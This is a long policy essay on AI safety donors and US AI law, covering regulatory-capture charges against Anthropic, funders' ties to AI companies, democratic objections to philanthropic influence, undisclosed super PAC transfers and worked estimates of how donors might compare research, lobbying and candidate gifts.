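Politico's sources feared a kind of regulatory capture in which the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes, and AI companies would face weaker rules on present harms as a result.

Supporters of open-source AI made Stigler's charge instead. Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to download and run. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. A licensing agency might well expect a developer to monitor how people use a model and to withdraw it if it proves dangerous. OpenAI can do both with a model that runs on its own servers, but a developer can't withdraw a model it has already published. Licensing could therefore rule out open release and remove some of OpenAI's cheapest competition.

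Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published its models, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Marc Andreessen used Yandle's terms in a June 2023 essay, and his bootleggers included people who earn salaries or grants for spreading alarm about AI.

These critics had their own interests, since Meta wanted to keep publishing models and Andreessen invests in AI start-ups. Wei and colleagues cite both men among the corporate figures whose accusations of regulatory capture seem self-serving. The mechanism the critics described is still plausible, but Altman himself proposed licences, so the idea did not depend on donors.

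Horizon describes its programme as nonpartisan, and a fellow works for the office that takes her on, not for the donor. This doesn't rule out influence, because whoever explains a subject to legislators also affects which parts of it they think are important. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation. The discussion was about company-funded posts, but donor-funded posts could have the same effect.

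In May 2024 Schumer and the three senators published a plan that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left most decisions about regulation to Senate committees. Blumenthal's licensing proposal did not become law. This outcome is closer to what Politico's sources feared than to what the open-source advocates feared, but nobody has shown that the fellows were responsible for it.

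### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, revived Stigler's charge in October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

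Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies below the revenue threshold. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

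The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller developers still have some lighter duties if they train a model above the law's compute threshold. Few start-ups do this, since training such a model costs at least tens of millions of dollars. His point about customers is weaker, because a company can welcome start-ups that build products on its models and still prefer fewer rivals that train their own.

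In November 2025, Sacks blamed the American public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires linked to effective altruism, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps the funding of groups concerned with extinction risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt lists hundreds of such groups and traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She concludes that the movement is top-down, with little grassroots support.

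Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups were more fragmented than Sacks suggested. He also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors supply much of the money. But a shared donor doesn't prove that hundreds of university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs act together. The $1 billion also covers efforts to study and reduce the risks, so it doesn't measure spending on publicity. Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the poll to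 show what donors achieved.

A campaign that turns the public against AI also seems unlikely to serve the AI industry. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that Amodei's warnings had added to opposition to data centres and were making business difficult for AI companies. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn 2026) covers the exchange that followed. Such a campaign might still favour Anthropic over its rivals, although Anthropic also needs data centres.

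Sacks repeated the capture charge that month. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then objected that any AI agency would become "a DMV for AI", where models would wait in long queues for approval, as people do at the state offices that issue driving licences. Slow regulation is a reasonable worry, but the queue would delay Anthropic's models too.

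### Funders' ties to AI companies

The largest AI safety donors have money in Anthropic. Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The next year, Bankman-Fried's businesses invested about $500 million, which the managers of the FTX bankruptcy later recovered by selling the shares.

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so they no longer gain personally when the shares rise. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but their philanthropy will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, far more than in late 2025, so the stake is probably worth much more than Forbes India's estimate of $500 million unless the vehicle has sold shares.

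Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its CEO, Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed their engagement in 2017, when it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, where Dario then worked. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Disclosing such a tie lets outsiders take it into account, but it doesn't make a grantmaker neutral about his brother-in-law's employer. Karnofsky has worked at Anthropic since early 2025. The tie is a weaker explanation for recent grants by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, because he no longer works there.

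AI company employees may soon matter more than any of these people. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Smith reported that people expect Coefficient, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, to handle a large part of this giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, was asked about the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation". He said it definitely was not, and described Anthropic's donors as a collection of individuals.

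Even if Coefficient is fully independent, this money gives it and its future donors a reason to care about share prices. By Ransohoff's estimate, a law that cut the value of both companies by 10% would remove about $37 billion from future giving. A donor who thinks the law would prevent a disaster might still support it, but she would have less money for the other good causes she had planned to fund.

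In 2024 several lobbyists at one firm represented OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund at the same time, according to a government relations professional who did not suggest that they had a conflict of interest. That year the Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed.

### Who bears the cost of the laws?

If donor-funded groups served the leading AI companies, we would expect them to promote laws that those companies want and that mainly burden their competitors. The table compares this prediction with the main measures AI safety groups have backed.

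| Measure | Who would bear most of the cost | Positions of leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic gave cautious approval after amendments |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI argued against burdensome state rules |
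| Defeat of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Companies that state laws regulate | Anthropic opposed the moratorium; OpenAI had asked for federal preemption |
| GAIN AI Act, dropped in 2025 | Nvidia and other chipmakers | Nvidia opposed it |

Most leading developers opposed the bill that would have constrained them most. Before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to him opposing rules that might push AI start-ups out of California, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. Lehane did not name SB 53, whose main duties did not apply to start-ups. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, publicly called the letter misleading.

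The exception is Anthropic, which was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, and the only major one to back it openly, according to The Decoder. The accusation of capture therefore concerns only Anthropic.

SB 53's revenue threshold protects small companies, but the law could still give Anthropic an advantage over the smallest companies above the threshold, because complying could take a larger share of their revenue. Suppose that complying costs each company $5 million a year. This would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. Even so, 1% of revenue is unlikely to keep out a serious competitor in an industry where computing costs so much more. Kahn makes a similar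 point about restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

Anthropic has a clearer commercial interest in restricting chip exports, because the GAIN AI Act would have left fewer chips for its Chinese rivals. Amodei argues for export controls on national security grounds, and says Anthropic gives up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Donor-funded groups support the controls for safety reasons. This fits Yandle's story quite well, except that the main loser would have been Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world. Their support would count as capture only if the controls were bad for the public, which is a separate argument.

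### Is the greater danger weak rules?

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interview sessions with AI policy experts in government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most of the experts did not think AI companies had captured American policy, though many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. When the experts described what capture might look like, most talked about weak rules or none at all.

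The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company can set the agenda by arguing that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or by publishing a voluntary safety policy that legislators treat as the starting point for a law.

Only three interviewees discussed using regulation to limit competition. One thought AI companies weren't yet trying to do this because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, given Anthropic's revenue. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, which is still a good point.

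The sample was small, and people who want AI regulation are likely to worry about weak rules. Wei held a fellowship at RAND, which has received money from Open Philanthropy. But some opponents of regulation have reached a similar view of the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because special interests could capture it, but finds that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. It presents other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, as at least as great a concern, because they might use an AI regulator to protect their own jobs. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* also describes research that found many forms of resistance to regulation by the largest AI companies, including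 lobbying and retaliation against whistleblowers.

SB 53 comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture if the charge is that its rules were weakened than if it is that they were excessive. Someone could argue that the public interest required the independent audits that Wiener dropped to meet opponents' objections. That claim about the public interest is the weak point, because good auditors might not have existed by 2030. If this was capture, the companies achieved it against the donor-funded sponsors, who had backed a stronger bill.

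Those sponsors may still have helped Anthropic unintentionally. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its existing practices made law, because it then avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic says SB 53 wrote existing practices into law, so any developer that did less would have to spend money to comply. But campaigners wanted those developers to do more, so a benefit to Anthropic is not evidence that the public lost.

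### California's audit laws of 2026

OpenAI's position has also changed. It supported two California laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. It also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, opposed the bills, arguing that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing.

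From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would compromise their objectivity, and they must keep records for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary scheme in which the state can approve "independent verification organizations", a model the nonprofit Fathom has promoted. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the public could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

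But neither law requires an AI developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Under one of them, an audit can help reduce a company's liability if its AI causes harm. OpenAI therefore has little to lose from the laws and may gain some protection in court. A small developer may find it harder to afford an audit and so get the same protection. Of the AI laws passed so far, these two look most like what a leading company would ask for.

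This doesn't make them bad laws. A state can't sensibly require audits until good auditors exist, and the prospect of protection from lawsuits gives companies a reason to pay for audits voluntarily. But friendly auditors could give companies legal protection without making anyone safer, so the laws' value depends heavily on how strictly California approves auditors.

The laws may also lead to rules that OpenAI likes less. Nine days after signing them, Newsom ordered officials to speed up the work by about a year. Mondaq reports that his order also raises the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch".

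OpenAI's support for mandatory rules is hard to interpret. Later that month its president, Greg Brockman, signed President Trump's voluntary agreement at a meeting that Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes as an endorsement of industry self-regulation over government oversight. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2024 that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. OpenAI's lobbying when Congress next negotiates a binding bill will be better evidence of its position.

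### Are funders too gentle with the companies?

Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, has made the opposite accusation, that many effective altruist institutions refuse to fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they want to keep their influence with AI companies. A reader raised her argument in *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a forum discussion of the 2023 story.

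The financial ties make this charge plausible, and it could be true even if funders did nothing improper. A grantmaker who has friends at Anthropic and hopes to advise its employees on their giving may find a proposal to work with the company more sensible than one to shut it down, without noticing that she is applying a double standard.

However, Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which Tallinn led, and they approach advocacy differently. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, and his money supports more 501(c)(4)s than Coefficient's does. Moskovitz has been much more cautious about advocacy. Coefficient's caution therefore probably has other causes too, such as fear of backlash and doubts about which policies are good.

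Coefficient also supports people who criticise AI companies. In 2024, in response to doubts about how often Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees publicly criticised the companies, the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser shared a list of examples. After a reader asked about two names on it, he agreed that the list had wrongly included journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining examples show that grantees could criticise the companies, but not how many critics never received a grant or softened what they said in the hope of getting one.

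### Motive, influence and effect

There is no good evidence that AI safety donors fund advocacy to enrich AI companies. A donor who wanted that could have joined the industry's much better funded campaign for preemption. The donors instead supported groups that OpenAI opposed in California and later subpoenaed. Anthropic's own motives are harder to judge, because the laws it has supported and its $40 million for Public First Action fit both its stated beliefs and its commercial interests. Its motives would be clearer if it acted against its commercial interests, for example by lobbying hard for a law that would delay its own models more than its competitors'.

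The companies clearly influence these laws. Anthropic obtained changes to SB 1047, and industry opposition helped weaken SB 53 and the RAISE Act. There is much less evidence that companies influence the advocacy groups. The most likely route is through the field's donors, as more of them come to hold shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. A group that depends on those donors may find it awkward to campaign for a law that Anthropic opposes, even if nobody tells it not to.

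So far the laws have cost the leading companies little, and nobody has shown that they kept a competitor out of the market. These modest rules probably benefit the companies mainly by making stricter ones seem less urgent. A federal licensing law could do much more to protect the companies from competition. Every developer of powerful models would need permission to release them, established companies would have the most experience of getting it, and open-source developers might not be able to meet the conditions at all. Stigler's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to funding a campaign for licensing than to funding one for incident reporting.

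## Should wealthy donors have this much say in AI law?

Even if AI safety donors promoted only good laws, and no AI company profited from them, a few rich people would still have far more influence over those laws than other citizens. The political theorists Rob Reich and Emma Saunders-Hastings have both argued that this kind of philanthropic influence can be a problem even when the donor means well. Their examples come mostly from education and health, but their arguments also apply to AI.

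### Private money and public decisions

Reich restated his case in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, a reply to his critics. It has four premises:

1. In a democracy, citizens should have an equal voice in policy, or at least an equal chance of a hearing.
2. A foundation's influence depends on the size of its endowment.
3. Voters can't remove the people who run it, and its founder's wishes may guide it for generations.
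4. Tax breaks make the public pay for part of its work.

Reich concludes that foundations are plutocratic (they turn wealth into power) and need a special justification. He finds one in *discovery*, his term for funding long, risky experiments that governments and companies won't attempt. A foundation may then promote a new policy if citizens and officials come to approve of it. He admits he doesn't know whether foundations do enough of this to deserve their tax breaks.

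The fourth premise actually counts more against research grants than against lobbying by a 501(c)(4), because only gifts to charities are deductible.

Saunders-Hastings argues that citizens should share control of decisions that affect everybody, usually through officials they can vote out. A large gift can move some of that control to the donor, even if it also does a lot of good. In a podcast interview, Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she gives the example of the Gates Foundation, which offered grants to American states applying for federal education money if they could show that their plans matched the foundation's priorities. A private donor's preferences influenced public schools, even though nobody was selfish or corrupt. She also objects to paternalism, in which a donor expects recipients to defer to the donor's view of what is good for them.

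### Is lobbying worse than research?

Saunders-Hastings (2018) argues in *Plutocratic Philanthropy* that donors can't avoid the objection by paying only for work outside politics, because influence can be undemocratic even when it bypasses political institutions. Reckhow (2023), in *Emma Saunders-Hastings*, a review of her later book, highlights the same point, that rich people don't need to corrupt a political process they can bypass.

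Private donors helped determine who could investigate one of the most serious AI incidents so far. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, and Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that such organisations would not exist without philanthropy. A lobbyist at least has to persuade officials who answer to voters. But Redwood can't make anyone obey its conclusions, and other researchers can dispute whatever it publishes.

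Reich's discovery defence fits research best. Saunders-Hastings would rather the public chose the experiments, for example through government grants awarded by citizens' juries or by lot. Reich replied that foundations can plan further ahead and are better protected from political interference. The history of AI safety supports his reply, since Coefficient began funding the field about ten years ago, when, according to Berger, people found it weird. But the reply does little to justify funding a campaign to pass a bill. By then the idea needs the approval of citizens and officials, and a rich donor has no better claim than anyone else to decide whether it deserves that approval.

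Placing experts in government partly resembles the Gates Foundation's offer to the states. A busy congressional office gets free expertise, and a donor-funded programme chooses the candidates it can pick from. Unlike the Gates offer, a Horizon fellowship doesn't require the office to adopt any policy. But voters are less likely to notice a fellow's influence than a lobbyist's, because lobbyists have to file public reports.

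So the democratic objection is stronger against lobbying than against published research, but it still applies if donors fund fellowships instead. It is strongest against election spending. Campaign Legal Center argues that a super PAC's money can determine who is able to run a serious campaign, which affects every issue the winner later votes on.

### Balancing a richer industry

Many donors would say they are only balancing the AI industry. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called this *countervailing power*, in which one powerful group limits what another can do. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to one of Public First's super PACs. He told Transformer he wanted to counteract as much of the industry's political spending as he could.

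The industry would keep spending on politics even if donors like Cohen stopped. Corporations of all kinds spent about $737 million on the 2026 midterms, more than half of it from cryptocurrency, online betting and large technology companies, according to a Public Citizen analysis cited by HR NEWS. If officials heard only from the industry, they would not be treating citizens more equally than they do now. A donor, like a candidate, can also support strict limits on everyone's political spending while still spending under the present rules.

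However, this defence justifies only enough spending to offset the industry's advantage. That advantage is very large in federal lobbying, but Public First claims to have spent more on the midterms than Leading the Future did. Anthropic also supplied about half of Public First Action's money. HR NEWS describes the contest as one between two parts of the AI industry, and Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among the companies buying influence. Even if the two rich networks were evenly matched, people mainly worried about electricity bills would gain no influence.

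Leicht concedes that his plans for AI safety money may look undemocratic and elitist. He replies that the money will come anyway, and that it does less harm if donors spread it across many groups and political camps. This may help limit the damage, but it can't justify any particular gift, because each donor can still choose not to give. Spreading the money could also make it harder for voters to trace.

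### Do polls give donors a mandate?

Donors can also argue that they are helping the public get what it already wants. Nearly 80% of voters in one poll supported SB 1047, which Governor Newsom then vetoed. If officials ignore a majority, paying for advocacy that gets them to listen could make policy more democratic.

But a majority can support regulation in general without supporting each rule that donors propose. Donors are also trying to change public opinion. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Trying to persuade people is fine, but a group that pays to shift opinion can't treat the result as entirely independent support.

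Election victories can be even weaker evidence of what voters want. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. An ad by Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC, praised Ben McAdams of Utah for having "fought back against MAGA". Another ad called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican backed by the same network, a "MAGA warrior". Someone who voted for either man because of his stance on MAGA was not expressing a view on AI.

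Berger, by contrast, told Smith that philanthropy suits "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but may never win over most voters and have no obvious market. He was talking about philanthropy in general, including global health, and not defending lobbying. Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* similarly describes foundations as valuable for meeting needs that majorities neglect.

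This defence fits awkwardly with the polls. If most voters want AI safety laws, the defence doesn't apply, because the cause has majority support. If they don't, donors who lobby for such laws are trying to impose something the majority hasn't asked for. This matters much less for research grants, because they don't create rules that people have to obey.

Both defences can hold if they apply to different work. Berger's suits early research on dangers few people had heard of, and the appeal to polls suits lobbying for popular rules. Even a popular law may have nobody to lobby for it, because each voter gains too little to hire a lobbyist, while a company that might be fined has good reason to hire several. Philanthropists can pay for that missing lobbying, as long as voters really want the law.

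In *The Tyranny of Generosity*, a review of a book by the political theorist Theodore Lechterman, Saunders-Hastings gives another reason to prefer this version. Lechterman defends tax breaks for giving partly because philanthropy can make up for the limits of majority rule. She doubts that those limits are a pressing problem in countries where powerful economic interests often capture institutions, or where passing laws takes more than a simple majority. American AI law fits her description fairly well, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Lechterman replied that such failures may be temporary, and that powerful donors could meanwhile give the people they affect some oversight of their decisions.

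### A say for the people affected

In *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that when public institutions don't give people a fair say, donors acquire a duty to include the people their decisions affect, and that considering those people's interests on their behalf isn't enough.

Their main example is a Gates Foundation HIV/AIDS programme that began in Botswana in 2000. By 2005 AIDS deaths had fallen significantly, but child deaths and pregnancy-related deaths had risen. Critics feared that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from ordinary care, and some complained that it had excluded elected officials from its decisions. The case shows how a donor could succeed by its own measure while people outside its priorities became worse off, although the figures don't prove that the programme caused the rise in other deaths.

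Something similar could happen if Congress passed rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for overriding state laws that protect children. Donors who care mostly about extinction might get everything they wanted, while families lost protections they relied on. Leicht complains that the child-safety groups and unions allied with ARI would never accept such a deal. By Saunders-Hastings and Reich's principle, their refusal is an advantage of the alliance, because it gives other affected people some power over donors' priorities.

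Donors can also give up some control by attaching fewer conditions to their gifts. Saunders-Hastings has suggested that only unrestricted gifts should be tax-deductible. American foundations already have a legal reason to make unrestricted gifts, since these are the simplest way for them to fund a charity that lobbies.

### Who paid for Public First's campaigns?

Voters can't judge donors' influence if they don't know who the donors are. A super PAC has to name its contributors, but a 501(c)(4) nonprofit generally doesn't. If a donor gives to a 501(c)(4) such as Public First Action, which then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports only the nonprofit as the contributor. The public can see how much the super PAC spent and on which candidates, but not where the money originally came from.

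Transformer initially found that at least $5.5 million had reached super PACs this way. None of it could have come from Anthropic's restricted gift, so it must have come from donors whose names voters could not see. By the start of July, Public First Action had transferred more than $11 million to its own super PACs.

It had also given $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that supports Latino candidates, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. Latino Victory Fund spent $1 million supporting Manny Rutinel in his Colorado primary and $1 million opposing his rival, Shannon Bird. A Public First spokesman confirmed the transfer after the vote and said that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements itself. The fund had endorsed Rutinel months earlier, so the money did not necessarily buy its support. The arrangement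 was legal, but neither group disclosed the transfer before the vote, so people voted without knowing that an AI policy group had paid for a large part of the campaign.

Secrecy about the terms of a gift can also be useful. According to Transformer, the mistaken belief that Anthropic's first gift could pay for campaign advertisements probably made Public First Action look like a stronger rival to Leading the Future, and may have attracted other donors. If so, Anthropic's money influenced the election without paying for any advertisements.

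Transformer's main criticism of Public First is that a group demanding transparency from AI companies should be more open about itself. It acknowledges that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes, since one helps outsiders find dangerous AI systems and the other helps voters see who is trying to influence them. A donor could consistently want only the first. But Public First argues for transparency from AI companies on the grounds that the public should be able to check what powerful organisations are doing, and that argument applies to Public First too.

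Cohen defended the use of the nonprofit by saying it "seems pretty standard". He is right that other political groups do the same, though this doesn't show that they should. Cohen himself gave directly to the super PAC, which reported his name. So did Jan Leike, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. Dario Amodei's gift was also public (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

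Leading the Future was more open about its election money. Its super PAC named all its donors, according to Transformer. Common Dreams reported in *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s* that the advocacy group Demand Progress used federal filings to build a public tracker of the candidates the network supported and opposed. The article names several of the network's main backers, although its headline refers to "dark money".

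The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, is no more open about its donors than Public First Action. Leading the Future funds it, and Transformer thinks it almost certainly has other donors. However, when Transformer compared the networks, Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit it examined that was passing money to super PACs. Leading the Future's disclosures also had limits. Perplexity, an AI search company with government contracts, could not legally give to a super PAC, but a separate entity called Perplex AI gave $100,000.

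### What would naming donors cost?

Some donors have good reasons to want privacy. OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofits for information about their funders, and the Trump administration has targeted groups linked to prominent left-wing donors. A donor might fear losing her job at an AI company or her business's government contract. If such people had to give publicly, some would give less or nothing. Campaigns would then depend even more on billionaires and on companies such as Anthropic, which are better able to withstand a fight.

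American courts recognise this problem. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had lost jobs and received threats when their names became public. *Citizens United*, the decision that freed corporate election spending, upheld disclosure rules but allowed exceptions if a group could show a reasonable probability that its donors would face threats or reprisals. Public First Action won't discuss its donors, so outsiders can't tell how many of them face such a risk. At least some people with a lot to lose are willing to give publicly, as seven OpenAI employees did when they donated to a super PAC that opposed their company president's network.

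A group could protect frightened donors without hiding the source of its election money. It could keep their names private and spend their gifts only on research and public education, where Transformer accepts that disclosure is arguably less important. Donors who wanted to influence an election would give directly to a super PAC. Under this arrangement, the roughly $13 million that Public First Action had passed to super PACs by early July, about a sixth of what it said it had raised, would have had to come from named donors. Voters would still not know who paid for the group's lobbying.

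## How could a donor decide what to fund?

Where a donor's next gift would do the most good depends on:

- what other donors already fund, or would fund if she didn't
- the chance that her gift changes an outcome
- how much that outcome is worth
- the chance and size of any harm
- the tax price, meaning what the gift costs her after deductions.

For gifts that cost her the same after tax, she can combine the other four like this:

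net benefit = (1 − r) × (p × V − h × H)

Here r is the chance that another funder would have paid anyway, p is the chance that the gift changes the outcome, V is the value of that change, h is the chance of harm and H is the size of that harm. The formula slightly undervalues gifts that replace other money, because the other funder can then spend that money elsewhere.

She can often learn something about r by asking. In 2026 ControlAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, accepted only gifts of $100,000 or more. The Secure AI Project wanted individual gifts of any size, because many donors would show wider support. Legal form is a less reliable guide. Research charities such as FAR.AI and MATS each received $30 million or more in 2025, but some charities that campaign in public were short of money, like the 501(c)(4)s.

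### A worked comparison

Suppose a donor is willing to give up $70,000 after tax. Because a deductible gift goes about 1.52 times as far, she could give about $106,000 to a research charity. Or she could give $70,000 to a 501(c)(4) that lobbies, or $3,500 to each of 20 candidates in their primaries. Assume that:

- Research does $10 of good per dollar, and there is a 50% chance that another funder would have paid.
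- Lobbying raises the chance of an AI law worth $10 billion by 0.01 percentage points, and there is a 20% chance that others would have paid. Kang's estimate for a coalition spending $66,000 unopposed was 0.017 points.
- The candidate gifts raise the chance of electing one more champion of the law by 0.35 points in total, or one point per $200,000. That legislator would raise the law's chance of passing by 2 points. There is a 10% chance that others would have paid.
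- Each political option has a 1% chance of doing $20 million of harm, for example by turning officials against the subject.

| | Research | Lobbying | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | $1.06 million | $1 million | $700,000 |
| Expected harm | None | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance that others would have paid | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Net benefit | $530,000 | $640,000 | $450,000 |

Lobbying ranks first by a small margin. If the law is worth $5 billion instead of $10 billion, the estimate for lobbying falls to $240,000 and the estimate for the candidates to $135,000, both well below research. Lobbying beats research only if the law is worth more than about $8.6 billion.

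With the law back at $10 billion, if the new legislator would raise its chances by 4 points instead of 2, the candidate gifts are worth $1.08 million and come first. They overtake lobbying at an increase of about 2.6 points.

Nobody can tell 2 points from 4 in advance, so two sensible donors could agree on almost everything and still rank these gifts differently. The exercise is mainly useful for showing a donor which of her guesses matter. Here, her guesses about the value of the law and the influence of one legislator matter a great deal.

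### Is political giving five times as effective?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, wrote in October 2025 that some opportunities to give to politicians and political committees seemed five times as impactful as the best 501(c)(4)s. He made the claim in an online discussion, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, without giving a calculation or naming any candidates. He recommended two 501(c)(4)s, the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project.

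An appeal to donors in 2026 repeated the figure, with a note that the writer had not verified it. It also cited Meta's $65 million in spending on state elections as a sign that this kind of giving works, though the spending shows only what Meta expected to gain.

A more detailed estimate appeared 19 days after Stein-Perlman's comment, when Alex Bores entered the race for Congress. One of Bores's supporters worked out how much money would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point:

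1. There was about a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. An extra vote would cost about $300, so 1,000 votes would cost $300,000. This comes to about $190,000 per percentage point.
3. Early money was worth 2 to 2.5 times as much, because it helps a candidate win endorsements.
4. Gifts to Bores might provoke attacks from the industry's super PAC, which made them about 10% less effective.

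The result was $85,000 per point on the day he announced and $105,000 later in 2025. The supporter also estimated that electing Bores would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 5,000. Every input to this estimate was a guess. The supporter assumed that wise decisions by the US government could lower the risk by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounted for a tenth of this, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. The supporter then doubled the result because Bores might later hold a higher office.

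The result of the race partly tests the supporter's estimates. Bores lost by about 5,000 votes after AI groups had spent nearly $30 million, according to The Information. At $300 a vote, Public First's $15 million should have brought him 50,000 votes, probably more than he received in total. Votes clearly became much more expensive as spending grew, though this doesn't refute the $300 estimate, which was for early gifts to the campaign itself. The supporter had also expected the industry's super PAC to spend about $2 million if the gifts drew it into the race, but it spent more than $8 million.

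In the worked comparison, candidate gifts would be five times as good as lobbying only if the new legislator raised the law's chances by almost 11 percentage points. At the launch-day price of $85,000 per point, an increase of 4.6 points would be enough. An exceptional legislator might have that much effect on a closely fought bill, but it is a lot to expect from one of 435 House members.

Even if the claim is right, it may apply to very little money. Bores's supporter thought that opportunities this good would come up perhaps once every couple of years, and that other candidates were 2 to 10 times worse. A donor could give Bores at most $7,000, and half of that was for a general election he didn't reach.

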